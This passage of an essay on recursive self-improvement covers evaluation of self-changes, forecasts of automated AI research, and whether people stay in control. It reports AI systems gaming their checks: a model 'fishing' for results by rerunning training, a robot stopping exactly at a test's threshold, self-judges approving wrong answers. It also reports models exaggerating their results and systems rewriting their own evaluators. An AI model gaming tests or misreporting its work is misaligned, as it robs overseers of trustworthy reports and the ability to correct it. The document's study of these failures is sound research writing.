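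Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that you have to define a score before you can improve it, and that turning vague aims into good measures is most of the work. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) lists some existing measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematics problems it solves. Patel adds that real advances tend to improve many measures at once. For example, researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images.

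Wu also thought that Patel had overlooked the work of producing good data. Patel replied by citing a study he had funded, in which Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without being experts in other subjects.

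This is a good answer for the near future, because people have already chosen these measures and a system could work on them for some time. But someone would still have to set a new direction on rare occasions. Someone had to decide that learning a new video game quickly was worth measuring, and a laboratory would need new measures if progress on the current ones stopped making models more useful.

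### Forecasts for 2027

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a new forecast of when what they call a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers with no AI. Such a system would have to choose research directions as well as carry them out. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress a lot. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

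They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main reason for the change is METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, their most aggressive model had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4%. They compare several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
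|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending the gain in productivity for each extra point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| The project's full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

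Most of these methods extrapolate from the same recent burst of progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In a typical simulation from the full model that matches METR's estimate, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Nobody measured that level of taste, which the model derives from Anthropic's overall rate of progress.

That is hard to reconcile with agents that gave up on their best ideas within hours. Both could still be true, because Kirgis and colleagues used an older model and the median researcher might not get a paper into NeurIPS either. But Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that more computing power for experiments probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the acceleration is weaker evidence that Claude has good taste.

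Tadepalli also points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. An AI that surpassed people at AI research might still need data from other fields before it could surpass experts in those fields, and METR's report does not cover how long that would take.

Patel makes a similar forecast for different reasons. He thinks AI is at most a couple of years, and possibly only a couple of months, from matching the best people at AI research, and that it will match the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is how quickly AI improved at well-defined mathematics problems, which he thinks resemble AI research. If research taste stopped improving, the AI Futures Project's forecast would probably fail, because its superhuman researcher must be able to choose research directions, but Patel's could still come true if trying enough combinations makes up for poor taste.

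Other well-informed people expect slower progress. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a conversation between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil sees about a 20% chance. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

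## Can a system tell whether it has improved?

A system could write excellent programs and choose sensible problems but still not improve, because it might keep the wrong changes. Most ideas for improving a working system make no difference or do harm, so a person or a machine has to pick out the few that help. The two-part claim leaves out this job. If a machine has to do it, and it takes a separate ability, an intelligence explosion might need three abilities instead of two.

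### Who checks the changes

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement and sorted them by two questions, one of which is what the system improves. In 393 papers it is the system's behaviour while people are using it, in 340 the model itself through further training, in 318 the evaluator, and in 139 the process of doing research. The remaining 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety.

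The other question is who checks the result. A person may review every change, as when an engineer approves code that Claude wrote. An automatic score may guide the changes while people review the results and decide what to release. In a closed loop, nobody reviews the changes.

Most of the papers describe systems that are scored automatically, with people reviewing the results. Chen and colleagues call closed loops "sparse" but don't count them. They sorted the papers mainly by title and abstract, and AI companies publish little about their internal work, so closed loops may be more common than the survey suggests.

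Their most important distinction is between systems that improve against a fixed, external evaluator and systems that also change the evaluator. They use the term "open-ended" self-improvement only for the second kind, which is rare. A system that changes its own evaluator may score higher only because the test got easier, as students might if they wrote their own exam.

They also rank evaluators by how far we can trust them:

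| Evaluator | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A program that checks proofs | Works only for claims that someone has stated formally |
| Running the result | A test suite or benchmark | A faulty program can pass, and systems eventually learn to exploit a fixed test |
| Learned judge | A model that grades answers | Is limited by its own ability, and systems can learn to please it |
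| Self-assessment | A model's confidence in its own answer | Is the easiest to fool |

A Gödel machine, which must prove that a change is worth making, belongs in the top row, and Absolute Zero's code executor belongs in the row below. Chen and colleagues observe that self-improvement has worked best near the top of the ranking, which they present as a general pattern, not a measured law. They cite an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without any outside check. The amount of new content in each round fell by 55%. Adding a single outside check in the third round restarted progress.

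One exception to the pattern is the coding agent ELITE, which relied on a learned judge, a model that evaluated its code, and did about as well as rivals that used benchmark scores.

### How a good evaluator can accept mostly bad changes

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes to itself, and only 10 are real improvements. If its evaluator accepts 80% of the real improvements and 5% of the other changes, it will accept 8 real improvements and about 50 changes that are not. Only about 14% of the accepted changes will be real improvements.

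Whether this matters depends on how much harm the bad changes do. If each real improvement raised performance by 1% and each bad change lowered it by 0.2%, the system would gain about 8% and lose about 10%, so it would end up slightly worse than it started.

| Situation | Real improvements accepted | Other changes accepted | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 | 50 | 14% |
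| Evaluator accepts every real improvement | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Evaluator accepts only 0.5% of the rest | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| 100 of the 1,000 proposals are real improvements | 80 | 45 | 64% |

When real improvements are rare, rejecting bad changes matters far more than recognising every good one. Proposing better changes partly makes up for having a weaker evaluator. But the evaluator's acceptances become less reliable as the easy improvements run out. If only 1 proposal in 1,000 were a real improvement, less than 2% of the changes the original evaluator accepted would be. An evaluator would therefore have to become stricter over time to stay equally reliable.

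A second test can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's. If it also had the same error rates, about 72% of the changes that passed both tests would be real improvements. If both tests missed the same flaws, the second would remove hardly any of the bad changes.

Random variation in test scores can even make a system appear to improve when none of its changes help. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) consider a system that tries 99 useless changes and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. On average, it accepts about four of them, and its score rises by about 2.5 standard deviations of the random variation. If the standard deviation were 2 points, the system would report a gain of 5 points without having improved. Claude Fable 5 exploited the same effect by repeating training runs to "fish" for good results.

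The calculation assumes that each score varies independently. In practice, a system tests all its changes on the same tasks, which can make the false gain smaller. Testing the final version on tasks that weren't used to choose it corrects for the false gain.

### Self-confirming loops

In a self-confirming loop, a system rewards its own mistakes because its evaluator makes the same ones. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then made it more likely to give the kind of answer it had approved. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

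Using more judges didn't solve the problem. Zhou's panel of models from three families accepted an answer only if all three agreed, but it still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou rewarded the model for correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the judge did not become more lenient, so the fault was in the judging and not in the training method.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning step by step before it answered. Models that could reason got most of the problems right from the start, and the gap between the share of answers approved and the share that were correct was only about 9 to 13 points. This gap can never be larger than the share of wrong answers, so a system that is usually right can't overestimate its accuracy by much. The risk of overestimation is much greater in AI research, because most new ideas fail.

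Zhou almost eliminated the errors by making the judge commit to its own answer first. The judge then accepted about 1% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the solution but could see the proposed answer while doing so. This worked because the judge, which was free to reason, could solve about 93% of the problems that the other model had got wrong. A system working at the limit of its ability would have no such advantage when judging its own wrong answers.

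### Model collapse

Model collapse can happen when models learn mainly from material that earlier models produced. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 *Nature* paper by Ilia Shumailov and others, in which models trained repeatedly on their own output. The models lost the rarer kinds of example, and their output degenerated.

Rare examples can be lost by chance. If one example in 1,000 is of a particular kind, and the next model learns from 1,000 examples chosen at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them will be of that kind. Its successor then can't learn about that kind from it.

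Real systems can avoid this by adding data from people, experiments or running programs. Theory suggests that some outside information has to keep coming in, but nobody knows how little would be enough.

Accurate scores don't always keep training stable, either. In another experiment the survey describes, a model practised programming and earned a reward only when its code worked. Its success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero.

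### Loss of diversity

A system that sets its own problems can also settle on a few types that earn a good reward but teach it very little. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to write mathematics problems and another to solve them. The problem-writing copy received the highest reward when the solver's answers to the same problem were evenly split. Between the first and second rounds, it settled on a narrow set of templates. Standard measures of repeated wording did not detect this, because the problems still differed on the surface.

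The researchers then blocked a random part of the writer's vocabulary in each batch of problems, so that it couldn't rely on fixed phrases. They tested the solver on six mathematics benchmarks after five rounds:

| Solver's average score | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| After ordinary training | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| With 15% of the vocabulary blocked | 39.3 | 41.1 |
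| With 25% blocked | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The larger model learned almost nothing until its problems became more varied, but the smaller one learned a lot even without more variety, and blocking too many words made it worse. Loss of diversity can therefore stop a loop almost completely, but it doesn't always.

### How strong is the evidence for self-improvement?

Chen, Zhu and Zheng audited the evidence in papers on recursive self-improvement posted up to October 2026. They found 90 studies that tested a system and described it as recursively self-improving. An AI assistant did most of the reading, and people independently checked a random sample that included 22 of these studies:

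| What the study did | All 90 studies | The 22 that people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Tested the result on tasks that played no part in choosing changes | 60% | 45% |
| Ran the whole process at least twice and tested each result | 22% | 14% |

When the AI assistant and the human reader disagreed, a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases. The lower figures are therefore probably more accurate, though the sample is small.

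Systems often gain less on other tests than on the one they use to measure their own improvement. The Mendel Gödel Machine gained 42 points on Polyglot, but the scaffold it developed gained only 10 and 13 points on two other programming benchmarks. The scaffold from a competing system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, lost 3 points on one of them.

In a more extreme case, a robot learning system accepted a change only after it passed several tests, including trials in new scenes, but the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. One test checked whether the robot's arm came within a certain distance of an object, and the robot learned to stop exactly at that distance.

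In 14 of the 90 studies, the system changed its own evaluator, and 8 of those reported no fixed outside standard for checking the changes. The Red Queen Gödel Machine does check each new evaluator against a fixed standard, but the panel that scored its mathematical proofs included its own grader. Without that grader's scores, the system scored 4.03, about the same as the 4.08 of a human-designed rival.

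The most important claim for an intelligence explosion is that a system has become better at making improvements. Of the 90 studies, 26 made this claim, and 23 of those included some kind of comparison. Only 4 compared an earlier and a later version of the improvement procedure using the same starting system and the same budget.

That comparison is necessary because the procedure and the system usually change together. Gains may shrink because the procedure has got worse or because the system has less room to improve, and they may grow because the system has become easier to improve. The experiment in *Hyperagents* that carried learned procedures over to mathematics marking doesn't settle whether the procedures had improved, because it also carried over the part of the agent that does the task.

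MetaRSI, described in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), passed this stricter test. It can change its training data, scaffold and parameters, as well as the rules it uses to propose changes. The researchers made two copies of one version, then used the original procedure to improve one and the updated procedure to improve the other. The original procedure added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

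This is good evidence that a system can improve its own improvement procedure, but it covers only one step, and an explosion would need this to happen repeatedly. Other results are mixed. In an earlier system, STOP, the updated procedure helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5. A test of another system, AIDE², compared a procedure that AI had discovered with one that people had designed. The two scores, 0.780 and 0.782, were too close to favour either.

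### Robots and driving

A judge can be right about everything it sees and still approve the wrong changes. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied this in simulated robot arms and self-driving software. They compared each system's own judge with a "sealed" judge, which tested new versions under conditions the system could not see or influence.

With the robot arms, the main problem was that the system's own judge made mistakes. The arms had to put an object in a basket, and in one round the judge accepted 65 of 196 failures. Many of the failures looked like successes because the arm was holding the object at the edge of the basket.

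In one set of runs, new versions of the driving software scored higher on the system's own test scenes but lower in Boston, a city that was not in their training data. A perfectly accurate judge using only the system's own scenes would have kept 8 of the 15 versions. About 70% of the drop also appeared on unfamiliar drives in the training cities, so the software seems to have adapted mostly to its own test scenes.

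The sealed judge did much better. On pairs of driving policies whose true quality the researchers knew, it accepted 11 of 12 real improvements and none of 59 changes for the worse. In simulations it accepted at most 1.2% of changes that made no real difference. At that rate, if only 1 proposal in 100 were a real improvement, the useless changes it accepted would slightly outnumber the useful ones. But the useless changes would do little damage, because it accepted none of the simulated changes that caused a substantial loss.

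Strict judging can also slow progress. In another experiment, the driving software learned from new recordings of expert drivers, and its gains did carry over to Boston. Its score there rose from 0.638 to 0.649 when the system's own judge decided what to keep, and to 0.674 when the sealed judge did. It rose to 0.689 when the researchers instead used accurate scores on the system's own scenes. The sealed judge's result was lower than this because it rejected small gains that it couldn't confirm.

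### Most systems improve where checking is easy

Tan and colleagues looked at 45 recent self-improving systems and found that 69% aimed at a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. They also counted self-improving systems in 22 fields and found 55, with none in eight of the fields. All but two of the 55 were in fields where people can check work by running tests, using a simulation or reproducing a known result.

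Weak models don't seem to be the main reason some fields have no self-improving systems. Models answer exam questions in economics, clinical decision-making, history and philosophy about as well as in some fields where self-improvement has worked, but nobody has built a self-improving system for those four. Across the 17 fields with suitable data, Tan and his co-authors found that ease of checking still predicted the number of self-improving systems after they controlled for exam scores. Exam scores were a much weaker predictor once they controlled for ease of checking.

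We would expect this pattern if unreliable evaluation were holding self-improvement back, but it doesn't prove that self-improvement requires a machine-checkable target. The researchers decided for themselves how easy each field was to check, and people may choose to build these systems in fields where experiments are cheap.

AI research does fairly well by this standard, because a computer can measure how fast a program runs or how well a model predicts new text. It is harder for a computer to measure whether a new line of research is worth a year's work.

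### What deserves checking?

Even a perfect evaluator can't show that a system is working on the wrong thing. A system could have accurate scores, varied problems and stable training, yet keep getting better at something that no longer matters, which Chen and colleagues call "frame lock-in". The other failures leave signs that a system could detect, such as less varied output. To detect frame lock-in, it would have to evaluate the standard it uses to judge everything else.

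Models are not yet reliable even at judging research directions that people give them. The survey describes a test in which twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had already rated. The models were generally too optimistic.

Chen and colleagues suggest testing for frame lock-in by giving a system an outdated goal and seeing whether it notices. One good sign would be that the system drops a project whose score is still rising, and later results show that it was right to do so. The later results matter because the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested abandoned ideas quickly but chose poorly which ones to abandon. As of July 2026, nobody had built such a test.

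The closest example in the survey is A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model. It worked for several weeks without human help and came eighth out of roughly 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching new highs while its external results did not improve. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign.

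This is impressive because the system corrected its own measure of success. But it had an outside result to compare with its internal score, and it kept the goal people had given it. Discovering that you are measuring progress badly is easier than discovering that the goal itself is no longer worth pursuing.

### Is judging a third capacity?

Judging an answer often involves some of the work of solving the problem. Zhou's judge became reliable when it had to solve each problem itself. But some work is much easier to check than to do. A proof checker can confirm a proof that it could never have found, and you can time two programs to see which is faster without understanding how either works.

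Judging also overlaps with setting a direction. Before the sealed judge could test the driving software, somebody had to decide that the goal was to drive well in an unfamiliar city. Every benchmark requires a decision like this, because choosing what to measure is part of choosing what to work on. When no quick test exists, judging a research direction means predicting whether it will produce useful results, which is much the same as having research taste.

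The remaining requirement is evidence that the system can't influence, because a system can be very good at solving problems and still approve its own mistakes. This evidence doesn't have to come from another intelligent machine. The sealed judge for driving applied a fixed scoring rule to scenes that the system hadn't seen. In natural selection, the environment provides the evidence without any intelligence.

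An intelligence explosion therefore needs reliable evaluation, which the two-part claim leaves out, but the machine doesn't need a third mental ability to provide it. Existing tests can provide some of the evaluation, and the rest draws on the same skills as solving and choosing problems. The tests for AI research would still need replacing regularly as systems outgrow them.

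## Could people and many specialised systems do it together?

A company can choose good problems and solve them even if none of its employees is good at both. The same could be true of machines, or of people and machines working together. The two-part claim would then apply to the whole process, and no single system would need both capacities.

### Comprehensive AI services

The most detailed account of such a process is *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, calls it comprehensive AI services. A service is a limited task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. His favourite example is a translation system, which could contain an enormous amount of knowledge about history, chemistry and psychology and still only translate text.

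Drexler thinks of general intelligence as the ability to develop new abilities. A single mind could have it, but so could a collection of services, if some of them develop new services. If a client wanted a system for designing aircraft, for example, one service would work out what the client meant, and others would propose designs for the system, build it, test it and watch how it performed in use. No single service would have to be good at everything, but together they could produce a system for almost any task.

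People supply the goals. Drexler expects them to do less and less of the technical work and spend their time describing tasks and evaluating results. He thinks they have little reason to hand over strategic decisions, because a machine that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. Even when a reaction must be fast, people can choose the strategy in advance. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy includes very rapid counterstrikes.

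### Improvement without a system that improves itself

Drexler argues that services of this kind could cause an intelligence explosion:

1. Advances in AI will let machines gradually take over or speed up all human tasks.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will let machines take over or speed up all of AI research.

The first step requires that machines can eventually learn to set directions too, which is much of what the two-part claim is about. But no single machine has to learn everything. Suppose one service looks for better training methods, another designs models, and a third writes tests. When the first finds a better method, developers use it to train new versions of all three, so no service edits itself. The new test-writer produces harder tests, which make it easier to tell which of the next training methods is best, so each round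 helps the next.

This is close to how AI improves now. Anthropic uses Claude to help build the next Claude, but the existing model's parameters stay the same. Drexler thinks a single self-improving agent would be harder to build than a set of services, because it would need the same research abilities and also have to combine them and act independently. Central development can also pool experience. For example, a self-driving car company can learn from millions of miles of driving a day and send the improved software to every car.

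Drexler also questions the assumption that people would slow the process down. He distinguishes participation, which means doing some of the work inside the research loop, from guidance, which means setting objectives and assessing results from outside it. Participation can delay the machines' work, but people can guide the research and monitor it for dangers without holding it up.

Even with people guiding the research, something has to decide what to try in each round between their reviews. If people review the direction of research once a month and each round takes a day, the machines complete about 30 rounds between reviews. If a round takes an hour, they complete about 720. Drexler mentions "R&D-management components" that would move resources towards productive work, which would involve choosing problems. His fastest version of the process therefore still relies on machines to set directions,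 but assigns this to separate services.

Separating the jobs also creates a risk, because a service that chooses projects depends on accurate reports from the services that carry them out. The models in Epoch AI's test of inventiveness exaggerated their results, and a planner that relied on their reports would have put resources into methods that didn't work. Drexler sees separation as an advantage here, since competing services can check each other. Those checks help only if the services make different mistakes, and the three judges in Zhou's experiment often made the same ones.

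### Tools that improve other tools

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether one AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, or go "foom". Hanson pointed out that people use ordinary tools to improve other tools, sometimes in a loop. If the loop is short and each tool helps the next a lot, they can all improve very quickly. But these bursts usually run out, and Hanson counts no more than three in history that substantially changed how fast the world economy grew.

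He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which keeps a set of such tools to itself and improves them until it can take over most industries. The closest real example he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team's 1968 demonstration included hypertext, video conferencing and the first computer mouse the public had seen. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without becoming radically productive.

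Hanson doubts that Engelbart's team would have done much better even if it had seen today's tools. Good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who make and use the tools. He asks why anyone should expect a single AI to succeed if UberTool would fail for this reason.

Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's tools didn't improve the part of the work that mattered most. A word processor saves people from retyping a page, but they still have to think of something to write. If Engelbart overestimated the share of writing effort spent on the typewriter by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20% would be only 2%. The result would be different, Yudkowsky says, "if your UberTool was itself a mind" and could take over more and more of the thinking that people do elsewhere.

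He also points out that UberTool would get most of its technology from outside. If it produced only 1% of the progress it used, making its own staff 50% more productive would speed up that progress by only 0.5%.

Yudkowsky is right that improving a thinker can do much more for research than improving a keyboard. But the argument about outside technology concerns whether one company could outrun the world. It doesn't rule out a worldwide explosion, because the world as a whole produces all of the progress it uses. Thousands of services in different companies would together meet Yudkowsky's condition if they took over more and more of the intellectual work.

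In a comment, Hanson asked why only changes to a mind's own design should count as recursive, since many inventions have made other things easier to improve. His objection to this use of the word is fair. An explosion depends on how much of the next round of research a change speeds up, whether the change is to a mind or to a tool.

### Specialists and generalists

The computer scientist Nick Szabo went further than Drexler and argued that a general machine would lose to specialised ones even if somebody built it. Modern economies depend on an extreme division of labour, and he expected AI to follow the same pattern. Computers took over arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting. Each had its own period of very fast growth, but general intelligence did not.

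Language models are evidence against this prediction. One model can now translate, write programs and solve mathematics problems, which used to require separate software. Szabo was partly right, because these models still rely on specialised tools such as compilers and proof checkers. But developers divide work between copies of a single model by giving each copy different instructions, so an AI workforce can do specialised jobs without a separate system for each one.

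Szabo also thought that machine learning worked well only where a computer could simulate the task accurately. For example, he said it was useless to evolve a program that evolves other programs, because the only way to find out how well it worked was to run it. The Darwin Gödel Machine had the same problem and ran its agents on real programming tasks. This is practical for coding agents but would be extremely expensive if every candidate were a new large model.

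Even if specialised systems beat general ones, an intelligence explosion could still happen. Szabo accepted that computers had been helping to improve computers since the first compilers, and that this might speed up economic growth until it approached physical limits. His argument is mainly about what kind of machines would do the work.

### The Intel example

If people and specialised machines can improve technology together, why haven't they already caused an intelligence explosion? In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described the chip maker Intel as a self-improving superintelligence. No individual could do what Intel does. Its people and computers design faster chips, which go into computers that run more detailed simulations and do more of the design work on the next chips. Yet Intel's percentage growth rate had slowed,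 as had Google's.

Vinding adds that each of these companies depends on the rest of the economy. If a million times as many programmers suddenly began improving AI, the supply of chips and energy would soon limit their progress. He also notes that most engines, power plants and similar machines already reach 15% to 40% of the efficiency that physics allows. A machine at 25% could double its efficiency only twice, however intelligent its designers were.

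Intel improved its own tools for decades without causing an intelligence explosion. Its staff could both choose problems and solve them, so having both capacities somewhere in the process isn't enough to cause one. This is consistent with the two-part claim, which is only about what an explosion needs.

The example is weaker evidence about what would happen if machines took over the research. Many hundreds of people worked on each chip design, and faster computers didn't make them think faster. Naam also measured the growth of companies, which can slow when they run out of new customers, even if their technology is improving as fast as ever. And the limits on engines don't apply to AI algorithms, whose efficiency has been growing quickly. The limited supply of chips and energy is a better reason to doubt an explosion, but it would limit a single superintelligent machine just as much as a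 collection of services.

### Would people stay in the loop?

A process in which people choose the goals may be possible but may not last. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that competition will favour machines that act for themselves. A tool works out the best action and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent also carries it out. Most people who ask for directions want to get to their destination, so they would prefer a car that took them there.

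One of Gwern's examples is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, the computer suggested several moves and the person picked one. By about 2007, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings and looking for new ones.

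Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from. For example, a laboratory might have enough chips for 100 experiments on ten training methods. A fixed plan would give each method ten experiments. An agent could run four on each, drop the worst five methods, and divide the remaining 60 experiments among the other five, so that each of those gets 16 in total. An agent can also behave like a tool when acting wouldn't help, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

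AI companies have moved in the direction Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says the companies are trying to make their models more like agents because users want this and it makes business sense.

Most of this evidence, though, is about choosing actions rather than goals. In chess, the goal is already given, which is to win. Looking for new openings is probably the closest thing in chess to setting a research direction, and people kept that job. Drexler's reply is also partly convincing, because speed matters less when a person is choosing a strategy than when a machine is trading shares.

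The less time each project takes to carry out, the more strongly competition would push people out of setting direction. Suppose people need ten days to choose a project and machines need one day to carry it out. A machine that could choose instantly would complete 11 projects in the time people and machines together took to complete one. Even if its projects were only a fifth as valuable on average, the laboratory would get more than twice as much from them. If each project instead took 100 days of computing, choosing instantly would save only about 9% of the time, and the laboratory would do far better to wait for the people.

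So people are most likely to keep control of the largest experiments, where a bad choice wastes the most computing power, but they could lose control of smaller choices long before machines have good judgement.

### When people set directions and judge results

Anthropic thinks its evidence suggests that we are probably heading toward a future in which AI does most of the work of AI development while people still set research directions and judge results. The company expects that if AI stopped improving today, 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000 as more businesses learned to use it. If AI kept improving but people still set the directions, 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

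At the top of that range, each person would direct as much work as 1,000 people do now. The head of an organisation with 1,000 employees sets priorities but can't choose every project, so managers choose most of them. In Anthropic's scenario, machines would probably have to make most of those choices. People would still set the direction, but in much broader terms, such as "make training more efficient", and the machines would decide which ideas to pursue.

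The difference between this future and one in which AI builds its own successors is therefore one of degree. Anthropic says that if AI built its own successors, people would mostly oversee and verify the work, and progress would depend on the supply of computing power and how quickly AI found ways to use it more efficiently. But people working with many specialised systems would already be judging results. As the systems took over more of the choices, people could move from directing the work to overseeing it with no obvious moment of change.

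If people made every important choice themselves, progress could still be very fast, but their share of the work would eventually limit it. If they made only the broadest choices, an explosion might be possible while they remained nominally in charge. They would still be in control only if they could tell when the machines had chosen badly and were willing to stop them.

### What is the "self"?

Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" is in recursive self-improvement. He observes that where we draw the boundary around a system helps us understand what it can do. He also connects self-improvement to how well each automated part replaces whatever did the job before. The boundary could go in several places:

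| Boundary | Who chooses the problems | What improves |
|---|---|---|
| One trained model | Mostly the people who use and train it | Nothing, once training ends |
| A coding agent and its scaffold | People set the goal and the agent chooses subgoals | The scaffold |
| An AI company | Mostly senior staff | Its models, tools and methods |
| The AI industry and its suppliers | Many companies, customers and experts | Models, data, chips and power supplies |

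With the widest boundary, AI is already improving itself in a limited sense. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry, worth $10 billion by the post's estimate, that makes practice tasks for AI agents. Companies in this industry hire experts in narrow fields, such as buying foreign businesses with borrowed money, to design realistic tasks and the criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these tasks to train their models. Better models could then help make the next tasks, for example by interviewing the experts.

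The industry chooses its problems, though no single person or machine in it chooses them all. The experts write the problems, and the companies decide which fields to pay for, based partly on what customers want.

Calling the whole industry a self-improving system can hide how much of the work people do. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky draws a comparison with factories, whose ability to copy themselves is a matter of degree. A factory might make 25%, 90% or 99% of its own parts and still have to buy the last computer chip. Similarly, AI systems might do 99% of AI research but get their directions from people.

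The whole process therefore has to both solve problems and choose them. Showing that a single system needs both abilities would require showing that they don't work when separated. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents couldn't tell whether an experiment had failed because of a bad idea or a bad test. That is one reason to worry about separating the two abilities, because whoever chooses the next project needs to know a lot about how the last one went. But a separate planning system could examine the code and data itself, much as people who run research groups already do.
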